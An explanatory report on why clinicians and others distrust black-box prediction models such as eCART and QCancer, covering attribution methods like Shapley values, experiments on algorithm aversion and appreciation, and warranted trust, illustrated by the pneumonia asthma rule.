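# Why people distrust predictions from black-box models, and how coalition-based attribution explains a single prediction

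## Predictive models, black boxes and explanations of single predictions

Coalition-based attribution explains a single prediction from a trained model by giving each input, such as a patient's age or blood pressure, a numerical share of the prediction. The best-known version uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Interest in such methods comes mainly from people who must act on predictions they cannot check themselves. A physician receives a risk score, or a loan officer a probability of default, from software that is often too complicated to follow or a trade secret.

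### What a hospital risk model does

eCART is commercial software meant to identify early which patients on ordinary hospital wards will suddenly get worse. Churpek, Carey and colleagues built its fifth version from the records of 901,491 admissions to seven hospitals in Illinois (*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, 2025). The records included what staff had measured and noted during each stay and what happened next, in particular whether the patient went to intensive care or died on the ward.

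A feature is one item of input about a case. eCART uses 97, including age, heart rate, laboratory results, the time of day and the concentration of oxygen the patient is breathing. Some, such as the highest respiratory rate in the past 24 hours, summarize earlier measurements.

A model is the rule that turns the features of a case into an output. In a trained model, an algorithm finds that rule by searching for one whose outputs fit the outcomes in the old records, so nobody has to write it by hand. eCART is trained this way, and its thresholds and weights come from data. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), by contrast, is a points system for vital signs that a nurse can add up without a computer. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) reports that the current edition, NEWS2, was based on expert opinion about which signs matter.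 eCART's algorithm, gradient boosting, grows decision trees (branching sequences of yes-or-no questions) one after another. Each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones, and the model adds up the outputs of all the trees.

eCART estimates the probability that a patient will go to intensive care or die within the next 24 hours. A prediction is that estimate for one patient at one moment, and eCART produces a new one whenever a new observation enters the record. A probability of 14% means that about 14 of every 100 patients with that figure should deteriorate. Nobody can check it against a single patient, who either deteriorates or does not.

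Churpek and colleagues rescaled the model's output to a score from 0 to 100 and treated 97 and above as high risk. When they tested the model on 1.77 million other admissions, patients deteriorated within a day on 14.2% of the occasions when the score was that high, or about one in seven. A score of 97 therefore does not mean a 97% chance of deterioration, and a physician cannot tell from the score alone whether a particular patient is the one in seven.

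### Two ways for a model to be a black box

A black-box model is a predictive model whose user cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says this may be because the model is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or because it is proprietary and its owner keeps its workings secret.

eCART is a black box through complexity. An earlier version, which *Comparison of early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration and infection* (2022) tested on obstetric patients, combined thousands of decision trees into one probability. A patient reader could follow any one of those trees, but not what they amount to together.

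The Epic Deterioration Index, a rival score from Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, is a black box because its details are secret. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* (2021) notes that nobody had publicly shared the details of its structure, parameters or training. Its formula might be short, but outsiders can't tell. Rudin thinks this is true of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. She also points out that companies that want to keep a formula secret have a reason to make it complex, since a competitor could work out a very simple one from its outputs.

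The two causes call for different remedies. Disclosure would make a short secret formula understandable at once, but it doesn't help a reader understand a model made of thousands of decision trees. An outside researcher with a copy of a complicated model can still probe it by changing a feature, running the model again and comparing the outputs. Most attribution methods work this way, so an owner who keeps the formula secret and lets nobody else run the model also prevents outsiders from using these methods to explain its predictions.

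A black-box model can be more or less accurate than a transparent one. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays. It used the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated above a randomly chosen one who did not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. NEWS, which a nurse can add up by hand, reached 0.829, compared with 0.895 for eCART and 0.808 for the Epic index, both of which are opaque models. These results should be read with caution because the study's affiliations include AgileMD, the company behind eCART, and because the Epic index appeared to do better than NEWS in two of three earlier academic studies.

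### Readable to whom?

Whether a model is a black box also depends on who is trying to read it. The ADHERE tree, a model for patients admitted with acute heart failure, is among the easier ones to read. *Prediction models and risk scores in different types of heart failure* (2025) describes how a clinician checks three admission measurements in turn: blood urea nitrogen against a threshold of 43 mg/dl, systolic blood pressure against 115 mm Hg, and creatinine against 2.75 mg/dl. The results place the patient in one of several groups, whose risks of dying in hospital range from 2.1% to 21.9%. Anyone who can read these measurements can see why a patient was placed in a particular group.

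(Being readable did not make it right everywhere. In *Avaliação da Acurácia do Escore ADHERE em uma Coorte Brasileira* (2025), a study in which 266 patients had the necessary measurements, the area under the curve was only 0.69, and the urea question was the only one that separated patients by mortality as intended.)

A decision tree that asks twenty questions in a row can have more than a million end points, too many for anyone to take in, even though it has the same form as a small tree. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) proposes a strict test of transparency, which a model passes if a person can take its inputs and parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. By that test, no type of model is inherently transparent. A deep enough tree or a long enough list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

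Lipton also notes that a large tree can have short paths. The million-branch tree is too large to understand as a whole, but one patient's route through it is only twenty questions long. A model that adds thousands of trees together loses this advantage, because each patient follows thousands of routes and the prediction is the sum of their results.

A neural network is even harder for the physician to understand. It passes the features through layers of weighted sums, and training sets the weights. If its owner published every weight, she could in principle repeat the arithmetic, but the steps would mean nothing to her. A single weight among many thousands usually corresponds to nothing in medicine, unlike a branch of a tree, which can carry a label such as "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Ferrettini, Escriva and colleagues (2021) remark in *Coalitional Strategies for Efficient Individual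 Prediction Explanation* that a picture of a network's thousands of nodes and paths is of no use to a human observer.

Training and profession also affect whether someone sees a model as a black box. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, describe data engineers who hand a finished model to clinicians or energy traders with a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have explained it. The recipients want to know how the prediction would change if they intervened, or whether the data hold up under all conditions. When they get no answer, they may dismiss a sound model as a black box. This is an observation from project work, not a measurement of who understood what, but it fits the definition, since the same model can be a black box to some readers and not to others.

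### Explaining a model and explaining one prediction

A global explanation describes how a model behaves overall. Churpek and colleagues give one for eCART when they rank its features by how much each improved the trees' splits. The most important include the highest respiratory rate of the past day, the oxygen concentration, the lowest systolic pressure of the past day and the heart rate. A hospital deciding whether to install the software can check such a ranking against medical knowledge.

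The ranking is much less useful for understanding an individual patient's risk. If a patient has a high score but an unremarkable respiratory rate, the variable at the top of the ranking doesn't explain her score. Ferrettini and colleagues give the example of a physician studying a cohort, a group of patients followed together. The physician may need an explanation for each patient as well as for the group, because a model often departs from its general pattern in particular regions of the data. Churpek and colleagues acknowledge among their study's limitations that their model is hard to interpret and that clinicians need a way to see which variables are driving an individual patient's risk.

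A local explanation meets that need by describing why the model gave a particular output for a single case. Ferrettini and colleagues show how the features that matter for one patient can differ from those that matter across a cohort, using a small model they trained on 409 Covid-19 patients at a hospital in Créteil, France, in spring 2020. The model uses ten features to predict whether a patient's condition will worsen. Over the whole cohort, age and the severity of the chest scan mattered most. For one patient, an obese 54-year-old man on insulin with loss of taste or smell and a clear scan, the model predicted no deterioration. His local explanation showed that the clear scan and his age supported that prediction, while his obesity, insulin treatment and sex counted against it. A physician who suspected that the scan had been taken too early in the illness would learn that the reassuring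 prediction depended heavily on the scan.

Such an explanation applies only to that patient, and a small change in the inputs can produce a different one. It also describes only the model, so it does not show whether insulin treatment really worsens the course of Covid-19.

### Explanations built in and explanations added afterwards

The ADHERE tree is its own explanation, because the three questions a clinician would cite as the reason for a risk group are the ones the tree used to assign it. Researchers call such a model interpretable, or transparent.

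An explanation made after the fact, usually called *post hoc*, is an additional calculation on a finished model. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) says that transparency concerns how a model functions internally, while a post hoc explanation concerns how it behaved and why. Lipton sees an advantage in being able to keep an opaque model with all its accuracy and explain it later, but he warns that a method designed to satisfy its audience may produce plausible stories.

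Rudin argues that an explanation cannot match the black box everywhere, because it would then be the model and the black box would be superfluous. It must therefore be wrong somewhere. An explanation can also reproduce the model's outputs in a different way from the model. For example, a model of re-arrest might use only age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in American data, so an explanation that cites race could imitate the model's predictions well while misrepresenting how it works. Such an explanation lacks faithfulness, which means correctly describing how the model behaves, however plausible or implausible the description sounds. Rudin's argument about perfect matching concerns explanations that stand in for the whole model. A local explanation covers only a single prediction, so the argument does not rule it out entirely, but it must still be faithful.

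For serious decisions, she advises building a readable model in the first place. She holds that complicated methods are seldom much more accurate on well-prepared tabular data. eCART offers some evidence against this. Its second version used logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum of the features, and reached an area under the curve of 0.775 on the 1.77 million test admissions, while the fifth version reached 0.834. But the fifth version also gained trend features and more recent data, and Churpek and colleagues do not separate those effects from the change of method, so it is unclear how much less accurate a readable model would have been. Hospitals already use models that nobody can read, and their staff need some explanation of the output.

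### Kinds of local explanation

Suppose a ward patient's score has just risen above the high-risk threshold and the physician asks why. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result. For example, the score would have stayed below the threshold if the patient's lowest systolic pressure had been 110 instead of 85. An explanation by similar cases shows the physician earlier patients whom the model treats as most like this one, much as doctors cite case studies to support a treatment. A rule states a condition that the patient meets and that is enough to produce the output. Rudin's example is a loan model with hundreds of rules, where a rejected applicant needs to see only the one that applied to her. An attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to the prediction, positive if the feature raised the score and negative if it lowered it.

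These answers suit different purposes. Someone refused a loan may care most about what to change, though Rudin notes that several different changes could reverse the refusal and that the lender does not know which is easiest for the applicant. Ferrettini and colleagues prefer attribution for users without training in data analysis. They claim, without testing it on users, that a set of weights is easy to interpret, while a counterfactual leaves users to draw their own conclusions.

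This report examines coalition-based attribution, which accounts for the way features act together. A respiratory rate of 24 may mean one thing in a patient breathing ordinary air and another in a patient already on oxygen, so the rate has no single effect for a method to report. A coalition is any subset of the features, treated as known while the rest are treated as missing. Coalition-based methods measure how much adding a feature to different coalitions changes the prediction, then combine those differences into a single share for that feature.

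## Why users distrust a model they cannot inspect

People who write about explainable AI often assume that users distrust black-box models because they cannot inspect them. If so, an explanation should reduce the distrust. Mirabile, Corazza and Alonso‑Moral (2026), in *Trust in human–AI collaboration in finance*, list opaque algorithms among the things that can erode confidence in financial software. But their review maps how 114 publications discuss trust, and they acknowledge that this method cannot provide causal explanations.

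Trust is the attitude that a prediction or a model is dependable, and it differs from reliance, which is whether the user follows the prediction. A physician may distrust a score but follow it because hospital policy requires it, or trust it but decide differently for other reasons.

Opacity is only one possible source of distrust. A user may have no way to compare the prediction with what she knows, or to recognize cases the model can't predict reliably. She may have to answer for the decision, or the prediction may contradict her own judgment. She may also have seen the model make mistakes, or dislike having no control over it. An explanation might help with only some of these problems.

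### An experiment with general practitioners

QCancer is a calculator that estimates the probability that a patient with certain symptoms has an undiagnosed cancer. In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022), 157 general practitioners (GPs) in England read descriptions of 20 imaginary patients who might have colorectal cancer. For each patient, the GPs estimated the risk and rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to refer the patient urgently to a specialist. They then saw QCancer's estimate, presented as coming from an unnamed algorithm, and could revise their answers.

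The GPs changed their inclination to refer in 26% of the 3,140 responses, but they reversed their decision in only 3%. Of the 95 reversals, 48 were toward referral and 47 were away from it. The British guideline body NICE sets the threshold for referral at a 3% risk. The GPs' decisions improved slightly by that standard, from 63% agreement before they saw the algorithm to 68% afterwards.

The GPs changed their risk estimates much more than their decisions, so the 3% of decisions they switched does not necessarily show distrust. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, analyzed the same responses and found that the GPs' estimates started 16.5 percentage points away from the algorithm's on average and ended 6.4 points away. Many of these revisions did not warrant a different decision. A GP who lowers an estimate from 40% to 20% has accepted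 a large correction, but 20% is still far above the referral threshold.

### Checking a prediction against what the user knows

Opacity matters when a user wants to check the basis for a prediction and cannot. A physician given only a risk score has nothing else from the model to compare with the patient's history. If she could see that the score depended on an incorrectly entered body weight, she would have a good reason to ignore it.

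Clinicians ask for explanations. Between 2022 and 2024, 13 clinicians at hospital centers in Austria, Italy and Germany were interviewed about a tool under development for lung cancer patients, a deep neural network designed to detect early signs of cachexia, a potentially fatal wasting syndrome, in body scans. Seven called an explanation essential, four called it nice to have, and two did not address the question. One wanted to check whether she had entered the wrong weight for a patient. Several at first misunderstood what the interviewers meant by explainability, and one took it to mean advice on treatment.

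The interviewers then showed them a mock display for an imaginary patient. It used SHAP, a family of methods that estimates each feature's Shapley value, to list the features that had contributed most to the alert, with a percentage for each. The features were measurements of organs and tissues from the scan, such as the iliopsoas muscle, the pancreas and torso fat. Seven clinicians said they were familiar with the features and five said they were partly familiar, but some of them meant only that they recognized the names. Ten of the 13 said they could not use the display to judge whether the alert was valid, two said they could, and one did not comment. The two who said they could were both specialists in nuclear medicine, who work with such scans.

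The doctors who treat these patients were therefore mostly unable to use the explanation many of them had asked for. They were a small convenience sample reacting to a mock-up, and a display built on familiar features, such as the respiratory rate and blood pressure in eCART, might have been more useful. Still, the interviews show that an attribution can reveal what a prediction depended on without helping the user check it. To check it, she also needs to know what the features should look like in a patient with the condition.

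### Cases outside the model's competence

A model can fail on patients who differ from those in its training records, and its output usually doesn't show when this happens. A user who knows this may reasonably distrust any particular prediction. Opacity makes the problem worse, but readable models have it too. Doctors in Brazil could follow every step of the ADHERE tree, but they couldn't tell from those steps that it would perform poorly there.

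A local explanation lists how much each input contributed to a prediction. It may expose a suspect input, such as the early chest scan in the Covid-19 example, but it does not normally show whether the training data contained patients like this one.

Information about how a model performed in testing is more relevant. Kostopoulou and colleagues told 80 of their GPs that the algorithm came from a study of 2.5 million patients and that, in a separate test, it had correctly distinguished cancer patients from others about 90% of the time. Of these GPs, 72 said they would definitely or probably trust its estimates. Yet the information had no discernible effect on referral decisions, although the informed GPs ended the study with a slightly better opinion of the algorithm. One possible reason is that most GPs already thought well of such calculators, which left little room for improvement. Another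 is that a GP can't tell from good average performance whether the patient in front of her is one of the exceptions.

In this experiment, the GPs had no knowledge that would justify overriding the algorithm, because the patient descriptions contained only information relevant to QCancer's calculation. In a real consultation, they would often have information that the model doesn't use. A doctor who departs from a prediction because of such information may be right to do so, and may still trust the model in general.

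### Answering for the decision

The GPs responded more to bad news from the algorithm than to good news. The odds that they would change their inclination to refer were almost three times as high when they had underestimated the risk as when they had overestimated it. One GP said that a low figure hardly affected the answers but a high one did. High and low figures came from the same opaque algorithm, so opacity cannot explain the difference. More likely, the GPs thought a missed cancer was worse than an unnecessary referral.

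In a later experiment, reported in *Determinants of physicians’ referrals for suspected cancer given a risk-prediction algorithm*, Kostopoulou, Palfi and colleagues (2025) had 200 British GPs judge imaginary patients before and after seeing an algorithm's output. They then asked the GPs about the benefits and harms of referral and the seriousness of missing a cancer. The GPs' views on these helped to predict who would refer, and seeing the output did not remove or significantly reduce how much those views mattered. Benefits to the patient mattered most, while consequences for the GPs themselves carried little or no weight. This counts against the idea that doctors mainly fear blame, although they may be reluctant to report such a motive.

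An explanation could help with one part of this responsibility. A clinician in the cachexia interviews pointed out that doctors have to explain to patients why they are choosing a treatment, and "the computer gave a high score" is a poor reason. But the doctor remains responsible for the decision even with an explanation. *Ethical and legal implications of implementing risk algorithms for early detection* similarly describes the purpose of risk tools for oesophageal cancer as supporting clinical judgment, not overriding it. A doctor may completely accept a tool's estimate of a 2% risk and refer the patient because she thinks missing a cancer would be too harmful.

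### Disagreement with the user's own judgment

Psychologists measure how much people defer to advice with a quantity they call the weight of advice. The participant makes an estimate, sees the advice and then makes a final estimate. The calculation is:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A person who first estimates 20%, receives advice of 10% and settles on 15% has moved half the distance toward the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully.

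People usually give their own opinion more weight than the advice they receive. Pálfi and colleagues describe early experiments in which participants estimated numbers of infected cattle and mostly gave other people's advice a weight of 0.2 to 0.3. Researchers have found similar discounting of algorithms. In *Advice taking in medical decision making*, Kostopoulou (2026) uses this literature to explain why clinicians often prefer their own judgment to statistical algorithms. Since people also discount advice from other people, their reluctance to follow a black-box model may have little to do with being unable to inspect it.

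In one theory of why people discount advice, opacity matters because people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's, so their own looks better supported. If this is the main cause, showing the adviser's reasons should make people follow the advice more. In other theories, people stay too close to the first number they thought of, or are overconfident, which gives less reason to expect an explanation to help.

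The GPs discounted the algorithm's advice less than most participants in such experiments. On average, they moved slightly more than half the distance from their first estimate to the algorithm's (a weight of advice of 0.54). But they ignored the algorithm completely in 29% of cases and adopted its estimate exactly in 27%. Those who gave a narrow range around their first estimate, and so were more certain of it, moved less.

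The further the algorithm's estimate was from a GP's first estimate, the more the GP moved towards it, although the proportion of the distance covered fell slightly. By contrast, in an earlier study where 15 GPs used QCancer in consultations with actors playing patients, the experienced GPs said they ignored it when it conflicted with their judgment. That study did not measure how far they actually moved. The GPs in the later experiment had volunteered for research they knew was about algorithms, so they may have been unusually open to them.

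In a 2023 follow-up study, Pálfi, Arora, Prociuk and Kostopoulou tested the effect of showing reasons by giving GPs a chart of how much each feature weighed in the prediction, based on the model's coefficients. According to *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024), the chart improved neither trust in the algorithm nor use of its advice. The researchers speculated that the GPs had found the chart hard to understand. If so, a better explanation might still work, but the result doesn't support the idea that missing reasons kept the GPs from trusting the algorithm or using its advice.

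An explanation can also confirm a user's disagreement with the model. If a GP learns that a low risk estimate depends on a symptom being absent, but thinks its absence means little, the GP has a specific reason to reject the estimate. DHInsights, a trade publication, describes a study in which trained clinicians strongly resisted AI explanations that did not match their own judgment.

### Seeing the model err

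Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term *algorithm aversion* in a 2015 paper with that title. In their experiments, participants watched a statistical model, a person, both or neither make forecasts. They then chose whether to stake their payment on the model's future forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person.

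Seeing the model's performance put people off, so opacity is not the cause of this effect. People seem to forgive a person's errors more easily than a model's. An explanation might help if it showed that an error came from a bad input, but many errors have no such cause. For example, when a model correctly gives a patient a 14% risk and the patient recovers, there is no mistake for an explanation to identify.

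How much this matters depends on how often users see outcomes. Pálfi and colleagues doubt that it threatens cancer calculators, since a GP sees too few patients with possible cancer, and gets too little feedback on them, to judge a calculator's accuracy. On hospital wards, however, nurses and physicians will regularly see apparent false alarms even if eCART is working as intended, because most of its high-risk scores look like false alarms a day later.

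### Control over the result

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up by the same three researchers, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. This suggests that some resistance comes from having to accept the model's output unchanged.

Control and transparency are separate, but they are easy to confuse because software often provides both together. A loan officer may understand every line of a scoring formula and have no power to depart from it, and an explanation doesn't change that unless the lender also lets her act on it. A physician can overrule a score even when its workings are hidden from her. The GPs in Kostopoulou's experiment kept full control over their referrals, which may be one reason they accepted as much of the advice as they did.

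### Algorithm appreciation

In other experiments, people preferred algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included guessing someone's weight from a photograph and predicting how well a song would do in the charts. The advice was the same whichever source it was attributed to.

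Later work has found the same preference in other settings. *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task* reports that participants changed their answer 31% of the time after advice from an algorithm and 18% of the time after advice from other people. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, doctors and nurses estimated the chance that patients with advanced cancer would soon die. On average, they gave an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.44 and another clinician's advice a weight of 0.31.

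These findings conflict with algorithm aversion less than the names suggest. The clinicians in that trial gave more weight to the algorithm than to a colleague, but both weights were below 0.5, so they still gave the most weight to their own estimates. A person who trusts their own judgment most, an algorithm second and a colleague least can show appreciation or aversion, depending on which two an experimenter compares. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own.

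The two sets of experiments also differ in whether participants had seen the model make mistakes. Dietvorst and his co-authors found aversion among people who had seen its errors, while the participants in Logg's experiments had not seen any. It may also matter whether people receive advice automatically or must ask for it. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, participants judging whether others were lying could request a prediction from an algorithm, and only about 32% did.

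The effect of expertise is less certain. Logg and her colleagues also tested national security professionals, who gave the algorithm a weight of 0.15 to 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 among lay people. The professionals discounted it even on subjects outside their field. But GPs, who are also experts, gave an average weight of 0.54. Pálfi and colleagues think this was because the advice came from an algorithm based on medical evidence and the GPs already had a favorable view of such tools. Being an expert may therefore matter less than what the expert thinks of that kind of tool.

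### Open formulas and opaque systems

Skepticism about algorithms is older than modern black-box models and extends to simple formulas that anyone can read, which suggests that opacity is not the main cause of distrust. Logg and colleagues trace the common belief that people distrust algorithms to a 1979 paper by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who was writing about formulas that do little more than add up a few weighted variables.

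QCancer's code is public, and Kostopoulou and colleagues found that it was the most common cancer calculator among GPs who had one in their record system. Of the 47 GPs with access to some calculator, 19 never used it. This is only weak evidence that GPs distrust a calculator even when its code is public, because they may not have read or understood the code. Kostopoulou and colleagues also suspect that the main obstacles are practical, such as software that fits badly into a consultation, so some of the 19 may have avoided the calculator only because of the time it takes.

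There is stronger evidence that people can trust what they cannot inspect. Lay people in Logg's experiments followed algorithms they had learned almost nothing about, and physicians routinely prescribe drugs without knowing how they work. People often accept something they cannot inspect if they have other grounds for thinking it works, such as a clinical trial or a good reputation. Opacity is therefore not enough on its own to produce distrust, but it can do so when a user has no other grounds for trust or wants to check a particular case.

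Surveys that ask clinicians whether they want explanations cannot show how often this happens, because what clinicians say about a model does not reliably predict whether they will use it. The GPs who read about the algorithm's testing mostly said they would trust it, but they followed it no more than the other GPs did.

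## Whether seeing the basis of a prediction justifies trusting it

An explanation that makes people trust a model more may not help them unless the model deserves the trust or the explanation lets them tell which predictions to follow and which to override.

### More trust and better trust

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behavior that an observer can record case by case. A model is trustworthy if it can do what the user is counting on it to do.

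Trust also requires risk. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a loan officer, who can trust a credit score because a wrong score may leave her with a borrower who defaults. Asking participants in an experiment whether they trust a model doesn't measure trust if they have nothing to lose.

Appropriate reliance means following a prediction when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) call following a wrong prediction misuse and overriding a right one disuse.

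| | The user follows the prediction | The user overrides the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance (disuse) |
| The prediction is wrong | Over-reliance (misuse) | Appropriate reliance |

Suppose a model makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and gets 80 right. A physician who follows all of them is right 80 times. A colleague follows 70 predictions, of which 68 are right, and overrides the other 30 predictions, of which 18 are wrong, so she is right 86 times. Her trust in the model is lower but better placed. If a display persuaded her to follow every prediction, she would make six fewer correct decisions.

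Trusting every prediction more, right or wrong, can still improve results if users start out too suspicious. A physician who followed a random half of the same predictions would be right about 50 times, so she would do much better by following all of them, although she would then follow all 20 wrong ones too.

Ratings of trust can't reveal any of this. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 studies of people who received advice from AI systems and point out that people may report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. Counting decisions with the table is better, but it can also mislead. If a physician has already decided to admit a patient and the model agrees, her decision counts in the table as appropriate reliance even though the model had no influence on her. Ten of the 22 studies count this way. Another ten record the user's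 first decision and, when it differs from the advice, measure how often users abandon a wrong answer for correct advice and how often they keep a right answer against incorrect advice.

The table also assumes that each prediction turns out right or wrong. One patient's outcome cannot prove a 14% risk estimate right or wrong, so a risk score can only be "right" in a weaker sense, for example that a better-informed estimate would lead to the same decision. A physician who tosses a coin to decide whether to follow a prediction may rely on it appropriately by luck, but whether she was justified depends on the evidence she had when she decided.

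### Warranted trust

Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Their test is to imagine making the model worse and ask whether the user's trust would fall. If a hospital secretly replaced its risk scores with random numbers and physicians kept trusting them because the screen looked professional, their trust would have been unwarranted even before the switch, when the scores were good.

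A researcher can also run this test as an experiment by measuring users' trust, making the model worse or better, and measuring their trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. Distrust can be warranted in the same way, so an explanation also succeeds when it leads users to distrust a bad model.

Warranted trust in a model can be extrinsic or intrinsic. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's performance in tests or in use, much as a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. Intrinsic trust comes from the model's reasoning. According to Jacovi and colleagues, it requires that the user understand how the model actually reached its output, and that this process match the user's prior idea of good reasoning. A lay person who doesn't know how to diagnose pneumonia therefore gains no intrinsic trust in a diagnostic model, however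 simple it is.

### Trusting a model and trusting one prediction

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) distinguishes between trusting a model and trusting a prediction. For example, a hospital deciding whether to buy eCART, software that predicts deterioration in ward patients, needs to know how it will behave over thousands of patients, while a physician at the bedside needs to know whether to act on one score.

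Trusting a model doesn't guarantee trusting a particular prediction, or vice versa. A physician may trust eCART in general but reject one of its scores because she knows a nurse mistyped the patient's respiratory rate. She may also distrust a model but accept one of its predictions because she had already reached the same conclusion.

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box's outputs for similar inputs. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor uses this list to decide whether to accept the prediction. To help someone judge the whole model, they propose showing explanations for a set of representative cases.

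### The argument for attributions

The case for showing a user the basis of a single prediction can be set out in four premises:

1. A user is justified in relying on a prediction only if she has evidence that it is right in this case.
2. A model's average accuracy does not provide that evidence when the case is unlike the ones in the tests.
3. Seeing the basis of the prediction lets her check it against knowledge that the model lacks.
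4. An attribution shows the basis.

Therefore an attribution can justify trust in a prediction.

The argument must also assume that predictions with a sensible-looking basis are right more often than the rest. For the model that gets 80 of 100 predictions right, suppose the basis looks sensible to the physician for 72 of the 80 right predictions and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. If she sees a sensible basis, the chance that the prediction is right rises from 80% to about 86% (72 out of 84). If the basis looks odd, the chance falls to 50% (8 out of 16). But if the basis had looked sensible for 18 of the wrong predictions instead of 12, the chance would be 80% whether it looked sensible or odd.

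Argument alone can settle whether relying on a prediction requires evidence and whether an average can hide a group of failures. Empirical studies are needed to determine how often models fail on unfamiliar cases, whether users can recognize a bad basis for a prediction, and whether a given attribution method reports that basis correctly.

### Evidence without reasons

Medicine seems to offer counterexamples to the view that trust requires evidence about the individual case. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century without knowing how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium as a mood stabilizer without being sure why it helps. Doctors have also trusted explanations that were wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed otherwise. From this point of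 view, a physician should care much less about an explanation than about whether somebody has measured the model's accuracy on the task she wants it for.

These examples show that a doctor can have good evidence for a treatment without knowing its mechanism, though they don't show that she can do without evidence. A trial of lithium is evidence about her next patient as long as that patient resembles the people in the trial. Premise 1 is therefore true if a track record counts as evidence, and false if the evidence has to be an explanation. So a user can often rely on a black-box model with good reason, and an attribution adds most in cases unlike those in the model's track record.

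### Cases unlike the tests

A model can have high average accuracy and still fail on every member of some group. If a model is right about 900 of 1,000 test patients, its accuracy is 90%, even if the 100 errors include all 20 patients with some rare condition. That average doesn't give a physician good reason to trust the model's prediction for a patient with that condition.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues explain in their university textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) that models tend to do well on new cases drawn from the same population as the training data, but usually do much worse when conditions change. One reason is that a model may rely on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in the data. For example, a model that recognizes cars by the highway behind them can do well on every test image of a car on a highway and then fail to recognize a car in a field.

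Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right on 94% of the messages set aside for testing. But when they explained one of its predictions, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The test messages came from the same collection, so relying on such words improved the classifier's test score. Rudin cites a similar medical example, a neural network for chest X-rays that picked up on the word "portable", which appeared on images from a particular type of machine.

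One objection to premise 2 is that a model can give evidence about an individual case without giving reasons. If its probabilities are calibrated, about 95% of the predictions it makes with 95% confidence are right, and about 60% of those it makes with 60% confidence, so a user can rely more on the first kind. Jacovi and colleagues make a similar point with a credit model that is no better than a coin toss overall but more often right about certain groups of applicants. A loan officer who knows which groups these are has grounds for relying on the model's scores for them.

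This is a good objection to the view that only an explanation can distinguish strong predictions from weak ones. But calibration is an average over a set of test cases, and it can fail on cases unlike them. Mucsányi and colleagues note that models tend to assign high confidence even to kinds of data absent from their training data. Confidence figures therefore help most with familiar cases, and for unfamiliar ones a user has to draw on information the model lacks.

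### The asthma rule

The best-known example of such a check comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an area under the curve of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another method produced rules that people could read, and one rule was that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia.

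The rule described a real pattern. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. But a hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would send asthmatic patients home as low-risk cases, taking away the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

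More testing on the same kind of records would not have exposed the problem. The asthmatic patients in the test set had also received intensive care, so a model that gave them a low risk scored well. A doctor could see the problem because she knew how hospitals treat asthma, and the model had no feature for that.

The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed this, for example by removing the asthma feature, but they could not find out what else needed fixing. Pregnant women might also have received extra care, for instance, and the network would then recommend sending them home. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but the researchers could see and change that weight.

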